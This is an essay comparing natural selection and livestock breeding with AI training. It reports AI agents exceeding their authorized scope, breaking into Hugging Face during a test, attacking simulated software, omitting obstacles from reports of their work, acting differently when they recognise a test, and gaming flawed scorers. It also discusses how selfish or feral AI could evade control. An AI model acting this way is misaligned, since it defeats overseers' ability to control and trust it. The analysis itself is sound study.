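A model that exploits its reward can also look cautious, and someone who reads only its prose might mistake the exploit for hedging. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studied a model trained to answer legal questions with rewards for surface features of legal writing. Those features became more common while accuracy fell, because the model stopped committing to an answer. The share of responses in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. The test had only 84 questions, but the paper proves that noncommittal answers are the best strategy whenever such a reward doesn't penalize failing to answer.

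More capable systems may also investigate the scorer instead of finding a flaw by chance. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

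Not every flaw in a score leads to reward hacking. Wahi points out that a scorer that adds the same amount to every answer's score still ranks the answers correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that the effect of an error also depends on the initial model and the learning method. For example, if a scorer overrates an answer that the model never produces, training cannot reinforce that answer. Noise in the parameters, as in ES, can also make training less likely to favor an exploit, but only if small changes to the model disrupt the exploit.

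Developers can make the objective harder to exploit by combining several scorers. Suppose that five scorers grade each answer in the example above, and only one has the flaw. The exploit's average score is then 2, which is usually lower than the score of the best ordinary answer among 100. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more general mathematical explanation of why combining reward models reduces reward hacking. Combining scorers helps much less if they share a flaw.

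Developers can also repair a scorer after a model exploits it, but the next round of training may then favor another exploit. The objective therefore changes in response to the model, somewhat as a host and its parasite evolve in response to each other. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes evidence that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows the divergence from true reward, but that each round helps less.

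### Contraception and evolved drives

Evolution also relies on proxies, but they are in the animal's drives. Natural selection depends on actual reproduction, while an animal's behavior depends largely on hunger, fear, sexual desire and attachment to its young. These drives spread because they usually led to surviving offspring in the conditions where they evolved. Contraception now lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children.

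People who expect trained AI systems to develop unintended goals often cite this example. Selection for reproduction produced humans who want things that used to correlate with reproduction, and new technology let them have those things without reproducing. An AI system might likewise learn to value something that correlated with high reward in training, and keep pursuing it when doing so no longer produces the results the developers wanted.

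People who are more optimistic also cite contraception. They point out that sexual desire was never enough to produce surviving children, who need years of care. Humans also evolved a desire to have children and look after them, and most people still have it. Foragers limited family size long before modern contraception, sometimes by abandoning or killing newborns, so other wants have always competed with the desire for children. On this view, humans still pursue much the same mix of things that selection favored, and a model trained consistently for one purpose might keep to it even better.

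Contraception did not give people new drives, as the optimists say, but old drives can produce very different behavior in new circumstances, especially when they don't specify an action. Curiosity, fear of death and concern for others are all ancient, yet they helped motivate the eradication of smallpox, which no earlier society could have attempted. A model could therefore keep the goals it had in training and still act in ways its developers never saw. How much this should worry us depends on what those goals are, which we can't learn from the human example.

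Contraception is also a poor match for reward hacking. A person who uses it to remain childless may satisfy a drive but leaves no descendants, so selection works against any heritable tendency to do the same. But a program that passes its tests with stored answers gets the reward, so training makes that behavior more likely. A closer parallel is a model that learned to please its users because this earned rewards for helpfulness, and that later flatters them when they need criticism. More training will reinforce the flattery if the reward depends on whether users are pleased, but can correct it if the reward depends on whether they were helped.

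## Do AI systems face the costs and bottlenecks that shaped organisms?

Organisms must build and fuel any reserves they keep, and the instructions for inherited reserves must fit in the genome. AI systems face some comparable constraints, but developers choose most of them, and not all of them favor narrow designs. Gradient descent also sets a network's working parameters directly, which removes one reason organisms rely on simple, general rules.

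### What an unused function costs a cell

A bacterium that makes a useless protein has less material and energy left for growth. According to *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression*, the measured loss of fitness is about one to two times the protein's share of the cell's total protein. That share is typically between 3 and 21 parts per million. In a population with an effective size of ten million, a fitness loss of 3 parts per million is still large enough for selection to outweigh drift, though a rival strain without the protein would need millions of generations to take over.

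Some reserves are a greater burden. *E. coli* has seven copies of the genes for ribosomal RNA, a component of the machinery that makes proteins. In *Regulatory perturbations of ribosome allocation in bacteria reshape the growth proteome*, Hidalgo, Martínez-Ortiz and colleagues (2022) found that mutants with only three copies grew faster than the normal strain in a simple medium, but were less able to adapt to other conditions. The four extra copies therefore look like a real hedge, because they slow growth in steady conditions but help the bacteria adapt when conditions change.

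*The bioenergetic costs of a gene* (Lynch and Marinov, 2015) reports that a gene generally uses a smaller share of the energy budget in a larger cell. Large cells can therefore carry more unused genes before selection acts against those genes.

### How twelve populations lost ribose

The *E. coli* populations that mostly kept their persisters for 50,000 generations come from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, in which twelve populations grow on glucose. *Mechanisms Causing Rapid and Parallel Losses of Ribose Catabolism in Evolving Populations* (Cooper, Schneider and colleagues, 2001) reports that all twelve lost another unused trait, the ability to feed on the sugar ribose, within 2,000 generations.

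Such a fast and uniform loss suggests that the ribose genes were a burden. The researchers tested this by isolating seven new mutants that had lost the genes and growing each in competition with its ancestor. The mutants were on average 1.4 percent fitter, according to *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (Cooper, 2000), the doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the study.

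But the genes were also unusually easy to lose. About 5 cells in 100,000 lost them in each generation, at least 15 times the rate that ordinary copying errors would produce. The cause was a mobile piece of DNA beside the ribose genes. A second copy of it probably inserts itself further along, and the cell then deletes everything between the two copies. These calculations show how much the high mutation rate matters:

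| What makes the mutants more common | Generations until half the cells are mutants |
|---|---|
| Mutation alone | about 12,800 |
| Selection alone, starting from one mutant cell | 1,774 |
| Selection, starting from the mutants that the high mutation rate supplies on the first day | 781 |

(The thesis gives 18,519 generations for mutation alone, but it mistakenly uses a base-2 logarithm instead of a natural one.) In seven populations, mutants had taken over by generation 500, sooner than any of these estimates. Cooper attributes this to hitchhiking. Other mutations with advantages of about 10 percent were spreading at the time, and some arose in cells that had already lost the ribose genes. *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* reports a deletion of ribose genes in another population grown on glucose, and also attributes the loss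 to both the selective advantage and the high mutation rate.

The 1.4 percent advantage may not come from making less protein. The mutants lost the ribose operon, a block of DNA containing six genes. If each gene produced a typical amount of protein, the six together would make up about a hundredth of a percent of the cell's total, and losing them would raise fitness by roughly that much. Either the cells were making far more of these proteins than usual, or something else about the genes was harmful. Cooper ruled out a benefit from copying less DNA, because short and long deletions raised fitness equally, but did not find the cause.

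Most of the populations' other unused abilities lasted much longer. In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) measured growth directly on a range of foods. After 20,000 generations, they found 165 cases of faster growth than the ancestor's and 99 of slower growth. After 50,000 generations, there were 119 faster and 167 slower. Cooper's thesis had concluded from a dye test of the cells' respiration that these abilities declined early, as a side effect of adapting to glucose. But Leiby and Marx found that the same test showed a decline even on glucose, where the populations had clearly improved.

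Most of the later losses came from populations that had evolved mutation rates about a hundred times normal. In the other populations, growth had improved in 80 cases and worsened in 52. Leiby and Marx conclude that unused abilities decayed mainly because selection no longer removed damaged genes, but name ribose as an exception.

A function can therefore disappear because keeping it lowers fitness, or because mutations damage it and nothing repairs the damage. A stored AI model hardly suffers such damage. The closest equivalent is the forgetting that further training can cause.

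### What presses on unused skills in a network

Many neural networks are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. A dense network does the same amount of arithmetic whether or not a prompt calls for a particular skill, so being able to parse Latin doesn't make it slower at writing code. A rarely used skill may take up capacity that a common one could use, but a large network often has capacity to spare. Plain training error includes no penalty for keeping the skill.

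*Weight decay* adds a penalty to the error. In its simplest form, the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared parameters, where λ is a small number that the developer chooses. If λ is 0.0001 and a skill adds 2 to the sum of the squares, the skill adds 0.0001 to the penalty. If the skill lowers the error by 1 on each example that requires it, training favors keeping it only if more than one example in 10,000 does. Weight decay therefore discourages reserves for very rare conditions, much as the resources needed to make protein do in organisms.

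Its effect on backups is less obvious. Suppose a signal in a simple network passes through a chain of weights, each of which multiplies it, and must arrive with a strength of 1. The network can use one chain, or two parallel chains that each deliver half the signal. The table gives the smallest possible sum of squared weights in each case.

| Weights in each chain | One chain | Two parallel chains |
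|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.8 |

With one weight per chain, two weights of ½ have a smaller penalty than a single weight of 1, so weight decay favors the duplicate. With three weights per chain, it favors a single chain. Weight decay can therefore encourage duplicating a single connection but discourage duplicating a longer calculation.

Developers may also reduce a model's reward for each token it writes. Suppose a model earns one point per correct answer, and checking every answer by a second method raises its accuracy from 90 to 93 percent. The check adds an average of 0.03 points per question, but if the extra tokens lose 0.05, training discourages it. If all the improvement comes from the hardest tenth of the questions, checking only those still adds an average of 0.03 points and loses only 0.005. A length penalty thus encourages a model to take precautions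 selectively rather than routinely, provided that it can recognize hard questions.

In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to reproduce a larger model's outputs, usually to make it cheaper to run. The small model learns a skill only if the training prompts exercise that skill and the model has enough capacity for it. Reserves for unusual conditions can disappear because the prompts never covered those conditions. On the prompts the developer does use, distillation can preserve hedging, because a small model that learns to match the larger one's full set of probabilities, and not just its top answer, also reproduces its uncertainty.

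Developers also have a reason to keep models small because serving customers takes computation, and small models have less room for rare skills. But developers can ease this trade-off with a *mixture of experts*, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of parameters. A block that handles rare topics then takes up memory but adds little computation, somewhat as a silent gene takes up DNA but the cell makes no protein from it. The whole model can therefore cover a wider range of topics than any single block. Organisms cannot as deliberately reduce the resources needed to maintain abilities they rarely use.

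### When connections are expensive

Nerve cells need material and energy for every connection, and long connections delay signals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether these constraints could explain why so many biological networks are *modular*, with dense connections inside clusters and few between them. They evolved small simulated networks that received patterns on an eight-pixel "retina" and had to report whether both the left and right halves contained a target object. In some populations, selection depended only on correct answers. In others, it also favored shorter connections a quarter of the time.

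After 25,000 generations with an unchanging task, the researchers compared the best networks from 50 runs of each kind. They also moved networks with perfect scores to a new task, in which the object had to be on *either* side, and repeated the experiment in the opposite direction. The modularity score measures how far the number of connections inside clusters exceeds the number expected in a random network.

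| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Networks that put left and right inputs in separate clusters | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Many non-modular networks could also solve the task perfectly, so selecting only for correct answers did not favor modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were highly modular. The connection cost pushed populations toward these networks, which also had fewer connections to tune. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reports similar simulations in which a connection cost also led to hierarchical networks. Hierarchy made adaptation faster even after controlling for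 modularity.

Kashtan and Alon had obtained modular networks by repeatedly changing the goal, but here networks became modular while the goal stayed fixed. Modules in an organism are therefore weak evidence that it evolved under changing conditions. They are also weak evidence of hedging, because the networks with a connection penalty did no worse on the original task and adapted quickly to the new one through further mutation and selection. A penalty on connections may even remove backup routes, since it applies to a spare connection whether or not the network uses it.

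It is uncertain whether gradient training would respond in the same way. Clune and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a learning algorithm produced more modular networks when it also had to keep connections short, but later work with other learning algorithms did not reproduce this. Ordinary AI hardware also does not penalize long connections as biology does, and setting a weight to zero saves no arithmetic unless the software or hardware can skip it. Developers could add a penalty for connections, but dense networks do not have one by default.

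### How much can pass through a genome?

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, which leaves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each. The genome therefore has to encode processes that grow a brain and let it learn, because it doesn't have room to list the connections one by one.

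Gradient descent does not have to compress its results in this way. Training directly adjusts all 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times the genome's capacity.

Selection also adds information to the genome slowly. The *If Anyone Builds It* essay puts the rate in human ancestors at a handful of bits per generation. It cites George Williams's 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* on the limits but does not work through an estimate. The simplest argument for a limit assumes a population without recombination. If half the members reproduce and their offspring replace the rest in equal shares, no type can more than double its share in a generation. If the population begins with 1,024 equally common types, the best one needs at least ten doublings to take over. Picking one possibility out of 1,024 takes ten bits,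 so selection has supplied at most one bit per generation. If only one member in eight reproduced, the limit would be three bits.

Recombination can raise this limit considerably, because selection can then improve many genes at once. Imagine a large population with 10,000 genes, each with a good and a bad variant that are equally common at first. An average individual has 5,000 good variants, with a standard deviation of 50. If the better half of the population breeds, the average rises by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 good variants. If recombination then shuffles the genes completely, selection can repeat this in the next generation. Selection would fix the good variant of all 10,000 genes in about 200 generations, at around 50 bits per generation.

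That figure is generous because it assumes that survival depends only on these genes. Many deaths are due to bad luck, and much of selection goes to removing new harmful mutations. Human ancestors have gone through roughly 300,000 generations since they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. Over that time, selection could have supplied about 38 kilobytes at one bit per generation, or about 1.9 megabytes at 50 bits. "A handful" is a rough estimate that depends on the assumptions, but either total is far smaller than the storage in a large model.

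### Does a narrow bottleneck favor general rules?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the bottleneck helps to explain human honesty and friendship. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. Genes could not encode a complete guide to when a lie was safe, but they could produce people who cared about their friends and often disliked lying. In their view, natural selection favors simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. A language model has room for a great many conversational patterns, so training can give it the right response in many situations without giving it any general concern for honesty.

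If this account is right, a disposition to be honest acts as a hedge. A person who has it misses the gains from some lies that nobody would have discovered, but avoids the damage from lies they would have wrongly thought were safe. A system that could store a separate response for every situation would not need to give up those gains. It could lie only where a lie would probably work. Its behavior might look like a general disposition during training, yet be unreliable in a situation that none of its stored responses fits.

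Storage capacity matters only relative to the task, though. A table of the sums of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries and takes about 1.4 megabytes. A large model could easily hold it, but selection would need millions of generations to write it into a genome at one bit per generation. For ten-digit numbers, the table would have 10²⁰ entries, too many for any existing model to store. To add any two such numbers correctly, a model would have to learn something closer to a general method of addition. Gradient descent therefore also has a bottleneck on large enough tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that gradient descent retains some bias toward simple solutions.

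A genome's limited capacity also doesn't guarantee honesty or friendship. Most animals do not resemble humans in this respect, and lions routinely kill the cubs of other lions, although their inheritance also has to fit into a genome. The bottleneck limits how complicated an inherited solution can be, but the animal's way of life helps determine which simple solution succeeds.

Simplicity also doesn't always favor cautious rules of thumb over a maximizer. "Predict the consequences of each action and choose the one that gets the most food" is a short instruction, at least for a system that can already predict well. A pressure toward short descriptions might favor that instruction over a hundred separate habits. Gradient descent's larger capacity makes it easier to keep many specific habits, which makes both a unified maximizer and general hedges less likely.

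### When learning outlasts the learner

In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the LessWrong forum, CuriousApe11 (2023) raises the possibility that selection on genes might correspond more closely to the choice of a training procedure than to training itself. Evolution shaped the brain's structure and methods of learning, much as an AI developer chooses those of a network. A person's experience then changes the brain's connections, as gradient descent changes the network's parameters. Steven Byrnes largely agrees in a reply, but notes that another school of thought, which he associates with Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, gives learning during life a smaller role.

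Quintin Pope makes a related argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted stage at which AI systems suddenly gain broad abilities, and methods for controlling their goals stop working. Pope argues that in most animals, each generation learns a great deal that is lost when it dies, while selection changes the genes only slightly. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, compared with a single step of selection. Humans reduced this loss by passing on learning through culture. Pope estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

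AI training has no such imbalance, because developers use most of their computation on the parameters they keep. Pope infers that human evolution is a poor guide to how AI abilities will grow. The argument also implies that biological examples of hedged heuristics come from two different processes, evolution and learning during life. A newborn's genes have to produce a learner that can cope with whatever language, food and climate it meets, so selection should favor flexible learning and broadly useful drives. Gradient descent, like learning during life, can fit behavior to particular experiences. A developer's training method might work on text, images and proteins and still produce a narrow model each time. Evidence of broad inherited drives is therefore more relevant to the design of learning methods than to the behavior that a given training run will produce.

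Critics of Pope's account reply that animals had ways around the genetic bottleneck long before human culture. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers pass on chemical signals and useful microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's brain that help control movement, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. If animals already had these channels, an inability to pass on learning cannot fully explain why humans changed so quickly. The critics suggest that culture may have been a new search process, in which ideas spread, varied and competed across many brains, and that it led to the use of fire, complex language and the division of labor.

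Pope's defenders can answer that a dam changes the next generation's surroundings but does not pass on a better way of building. This seems a fair defense of a weaker claim, that other animals rarely accumulate improvements from learning. It does not settle what started human culture, and the critics are right that this uncertainty makes any lesson for AI less secure.

If culture is a separate search process, some human caution may come from neither genes nor individual experience. A village that keeps a grain reserve may be following a custom that spread because villages without reserves starved. Language models can learn such customs from human text, so a model may recommend savings and backup plans even if its training never rewarded it for the results of being cautious. Later reinforcement learning could strengthen or remove this habit, depending on whether it earns reward.

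## What changes when designers choose what is selected?

Designers can prepare for a failure that has never happened, which natural selection can't do, so they can build hedged AI systems in conditions that would never produce a hedged organism. Whether they do depends on what they measure and what their customers pay for. Livestock breeding, where people also choose what to select, gives some idea of the likely results.

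### What foresight adds

Natural selection acts only on differences that already affect reproduction. If a mutation would protect fish from a disease that doesn't exist yet, that protection doesn't help the mutation spread today.

Engineers can guard against a failure before it happens. Suppose a reactor's cooling pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If a second pump is equally reliable and fails independently, the chance that neither starts is one in a million. Engineers can calculate this and install the second pump without ever having seen a reactor melt down. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that nuclear regulators can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant. Advanced AI could do harm in many more ways, some of which nobody has thought of, so they accept that regulating it may be harder.

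Designers also decide how much a failure matters. If a spare organ lowers an animal's reproduction by 0.1 percent and prevents a failure that kills one animal in 10,000, selection will tend to remove the organ, because animals with it leave fewer offspring on average. A hospital can buy a generator for an equally rare power cut because its managers care about the patients, even if the purchase loses money.

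In evolution, every intermediate version also has to survive. Arthur illustrates this with a word puzzle in which the player turns HEAD into TAIL by changing one letter at a time, and every step must be a word: HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. For some pairs of words, no such path exists. A designer can cross out one word and write the other. In giraffes, a nerve to the voice box runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and runs back up, a detour of several meters. The loop was short in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors, and evolution gradually lengthened it without rerouting the nerve. An AI developer can replace a whole component at once and keep the old version in case the new one is worse.

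Developers can also test models under conditions that users haven't met yet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the company's flagship model of September 2026, describes tests with a broken search tool, with hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads, and with simulated use inside the company. If a model fails, developers can correct it before anyone depends on it. But the tests cover only what their designers thought of, and designers often think of a danger because something has already gone wrong.

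### Is breeding a closer comparison?

Some critics of the comparison with natural selection propose selective breeding instead. A breeder decides where animals live, what they have to do and which of them reproduce. An AI developer likewise chooses the text, the tasks and the rewards. These critics argue that we should judge AI training by how well animals turned out by their breeders' standards. They consider it a mistake to judge it by whether humans pursue reproduction, because nobody chose what humans were selected for.

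Some people see dogs as an encouraging precedent for training AI. Thousands of years of living with people have made dogs much tamer than wolves, and the breeds most likely to attack people are mostly those that breeders selected for aggression. People who cite this precedent expect gradient descent to do even better, because it doesn't have to wait for useful variants to appear. A language model can also describe an ideal companion in detail, whereas a dog's genome contains nothing like that concept.

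Breeding seems a better comparison than wild evolution, but it is less reassuring than the example of dogs suggests. A model that can describe good behavior may not behave well. Dogs have also never been more capable than their owners, so we can learn little from them about what a doglike mind would do with far more power. And the breeders who selected for friendliness did so deliberately, so to see what happens to traits that breeders neglect, we need to look at animals that people selected for something else.

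### Chickens that can't walk and cows that can't conceive

*Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005* (Zuidhof et al., 2014) compares three strains of meat chicken. A university had kept two of them without further selection, one since 1957 and the other since 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. At 56 days old, the 1957, 1978 and 2005 birds weighed on average 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams. Since they all ate the same feed, breeding accounts for the difference.

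The faster growth came with leg problems. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles et al., 2008) covers 51,000 British birds, assessed at an average age of 40 days. About 28 percent walked poorly and 3 percent could hardly walk, even though farmers had already removed severely lame birds. Breeding was only part of the cause. Genetic strain was a risk factor, but so were short nights, crowding and the type of feed, several of which also affect how fast a bird grows. Farmers also have to ration the feed of the parent birds, which otherwise become too heavy to breed well. Modern broilers are narrowly optimized for a setting that people manage closely.

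Dairy cows had a similar problem with fertility. The average American cow gave more than three times as much milk in 2000 as in 1950. In New York, the share of first inseminations that led to pregnancy fell from about 65 percent in 1951 to about 40 percent in the late 1990s. *Reproductive Loss in High-Producing Dairy Cattle* (Lucy, 2001) argued that high milk production explained only part of the decline. Herds had also become larger, which makes it harder to notice when a cow is ready to breed. Other researchers have blamed inbreeding, disease and poor nutrition after calving.

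Breeders can respond by selecting on an index, a weighted sum of several traits. The rule for a population's average traits from Otwinowski and LaMont applies here too, with the breeder's weights in place of the slopes of fitness:

change in average traits is proportional to Σ × weights

Suppose that genes for high yield tend to reduce fertility and leg health, with a correlation of −0.3 in each case, and that fertility and leg health are unrelated. The index gives yield a weight of 1 and leg health a weight of 0, because nobody records leg health. The table shows the change per generation if the breeder is equally strict each time, on a scale where selecting for yield alone raises yield by 1.

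| Weight on fertility | Yield | Fertility | Leg health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.3 | +0.95 | 0.00 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | +0.87 | +0.21 | −0.31 |
| 1 | +0.59 | +0.59 | −0.25 |

Keeping fertility steady slows the improvement in yield by only 5 percent. Leg health keeps declining at almost the same rate as before.

The United States added a measure of fertility, the daughter pregnancy rate, to its main dairy index in 2003. Genetic differences account for only about 4 percent of the variation in this measure, so breeders need records from many cows to tell a good bull from a bad one. *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals in US Holstein dairy cattle* (García-Ruiz et al., 2016) found that the genetic trend in fertility went from roughly zero to strongly favorable after breeders began selecting by DNA tests around 2009. Farmers had also adopted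 hormone treatments that let them inseminate cows on a schedule, so not all of the recovery in pregnancies was genetic. Still, the genetic improvement began after breeders had both a reason to select for fertility and a good way to measure it.

AI designers, like animal breeders, get robustness in what they measure. Selecting on a narrow index tends to produce animals that do well only on the traits in that index, and a trait that nobody measures can deteriorate even when it would have been easy to protect.

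### Would competition make AI systems selfish?

Competition can limit how much designers are willing to spend on robustness or safety. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it will also make selfish AI systems widespread. He says AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection because companies will run agents with different goals and restrictions, later systems will copy features of earlier ones, and some designs will spread more than others. Since natural selection usually favors selfish behavior, he expects the most influential agents to be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI could be selfish without caring about itself, for instance by helping people build more intelligent systems that they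 understand less well.

Hendrycks describes how this might happen, in a scenario he calls speculative. One company tells its agents never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they generally do better. Rivals copy the second company or lose business. Companies also stop checking their agents' work after months without a mistake, and they start giving them vague goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire people. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, and many generations can pass in minutes.

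Animals sometimes evolve to help each other, usually because they are related or can expect help in return. Hendrycks doubts that either reason would protect people, because AI systems would not be our relatives, and systems that surpassed us at everything would need little help from us.

An agent that always makes the best choice can't lose by having an extra option, but an agent that makes mistakes can. For example, an agent might earn 1 unit from each undetected crime, lose 50 units for each discovered one, and break the law only when it expects to get away with it. If those forecasts are right 95 percent of the time, it loses an average of 1.55 units per crime and would do better by never breaking the law. If they are right 99 percent of the time, it gains an average of 0.49 units per crime. The break-even point is about 98 percent. Firm rules can therefore win in a competitive market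 while detection is common and penalties are heavy, but their advantage shrinks as agents get better at predicting when they will be caught. This supports Hendrycks's worry about very capable systems more than it supports a general law that selfish designs win.

### Domesticated or feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They rely on Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolving populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from a few parents with small random changes, and nobody plans which will survive. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from many sources, including their rivals, and make large deliberate changes. Above all, people decide which systems to copy. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so dog breeding meets them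 just as evolution in the wild does.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using the broad definition to show that AI systems evolve, then predicting what they will be like from a much narrower definition, blind selection without a planner. When people do the selecting, meekness can be an advantage. It has been one in dogs, because breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems meet that standard, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. A domesticated population isn't necessarily safe, since fighting dogs are domesticated, and so would be a weapon that an army selected for killing efficiently.

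Boudry and Friederich also dispute that competition always erodes safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about crashes and regulators investigate them. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed failures in its security. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades, despite early predictions that providers would compete by skimping on safety.

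Their criticism of the argument from Lewontin's conditions seems right. But human control is weaker protection than it sounds, because breeders don't notice changes in what they don't measure, and they have produced lame chickens without wanting to. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders who knew nothing about genes sometimes produced poisonous crops by accident, but they see no reason why such accidents would favor selfishness in particular. One possible reason is that a willingness to ignore restrictions may help an agent finish difficult tasks. A developer who rewarded finished tasks could then unintentionally select for that willingness.

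Unlike a cow, a capable system might also notice what its developers select for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system that hides selfish aims must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They are right about origins, but hiding could still preserve a trait that arose in some other way, and developers would then have trouble removing it.

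Another objection is that nobody can switch natural selection off. However a developer writes or trains a system, the code that ends up running on more machines lasts. This is true, but it doesn't show that natural selection will outweigh the developer's choices. Farmers can't switch natural selection off either, yet breeders have still shaped dairy cows. Unintended selection needs heritable differences and enough time to outweigh people's deliberate choices.

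Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that AI systems could become dangerously selfish if they "go feral," copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power. Escaping from a test environment would not be enough to cause this. A program that copies itself perfectly, as most computer viruses do, produces no new variants for selection to act on. Intelligent systems might also plan their own successors, in which case their evolution would again have a designer, though not a human one.

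Feral systems would also bring back some of the conditions that favor hedging in organisms. Their lineages would grow by multiplication, and one security update might disable every copy of a version at once, just as a drought hits every plant in a valley. Lineages with varied or dormant members would then be more likely to survive. Biological evidence for hedging would therefore apply best to AI systems that people had lost control of. It would offer little reassurance there, because a hedged population of selfish programs would be harder to shut down than a uniform one.

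### Selection by release

When humans control selection, much of it happens after a training run has finished. Developers discard some models and release others, and customers decide which of the released models to use. These choices alone are a weak force, since picking the best of eight finished models supplies at most three bits of information. But a developer also learns why a model failed and can use that knowledge in the next one, whereas natural selection involves no record of why an animal died.

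In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond the task it was authorized to do and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. In breeding terms, OpenAI was using an index with a minimum standard for safety, so greater ability could not make up for failing to meet it.

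The model's faults may have been linked to its strengths, as milk yield and fertility are linked in cows. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less "lazy" than before, meaning less likely to slacken on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to balance persistence against unauthorized behavior. The persistence and the unauthorized behavior may both come from a tendency to keep going, in a model that doesn't distinguish an obstacle from a prohibition. If so, rewarding persistence alone would make the unauthorized behavior worse, but the table for cows shows that such a link need not stop developers from improving both traits.

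OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it came out nearly two months after the company dropped the earlier version. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, a precaution that works whether or not the models have improved. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, according to which the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. The comparison is with GPT-6, so the new model may still have been better than the one OpenAI shelved, but the release standard evidently allowed some decline from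 the last public version.

Tests of the same trait can also disagree. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a different test, in which models could attack the supply chain of simulated software that they had no permission to touch. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued after being told that anything not listed was off limits.

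The institute tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that the model's awareness of the simulation might have affected its behavior, so the institute's figures don't predict how often the public version would do this. But the two tests rank the same two models in opposite orders. A developer who used only the first test could release a model believing it had solved the problem.

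More testing doesn't fully remove this risk, because models may behave differently when they recognize a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of doing so than GPT-6 Astra, according to the safety report that thezvi quotes. Dairy breeders don't have this problem, because a cow doesn't change how much milk she gives to match what she thinks the breeder wants.

### What do customers reward?

Darwin distinguished deliberate breeding from "unconscious selection," in which people keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed. Customers select AI models in this second way. Nobody who switches to a more agreeable chatbot intends to make chatbots flatter people, but if enough customers switch, developers have a reason to build ones that do.

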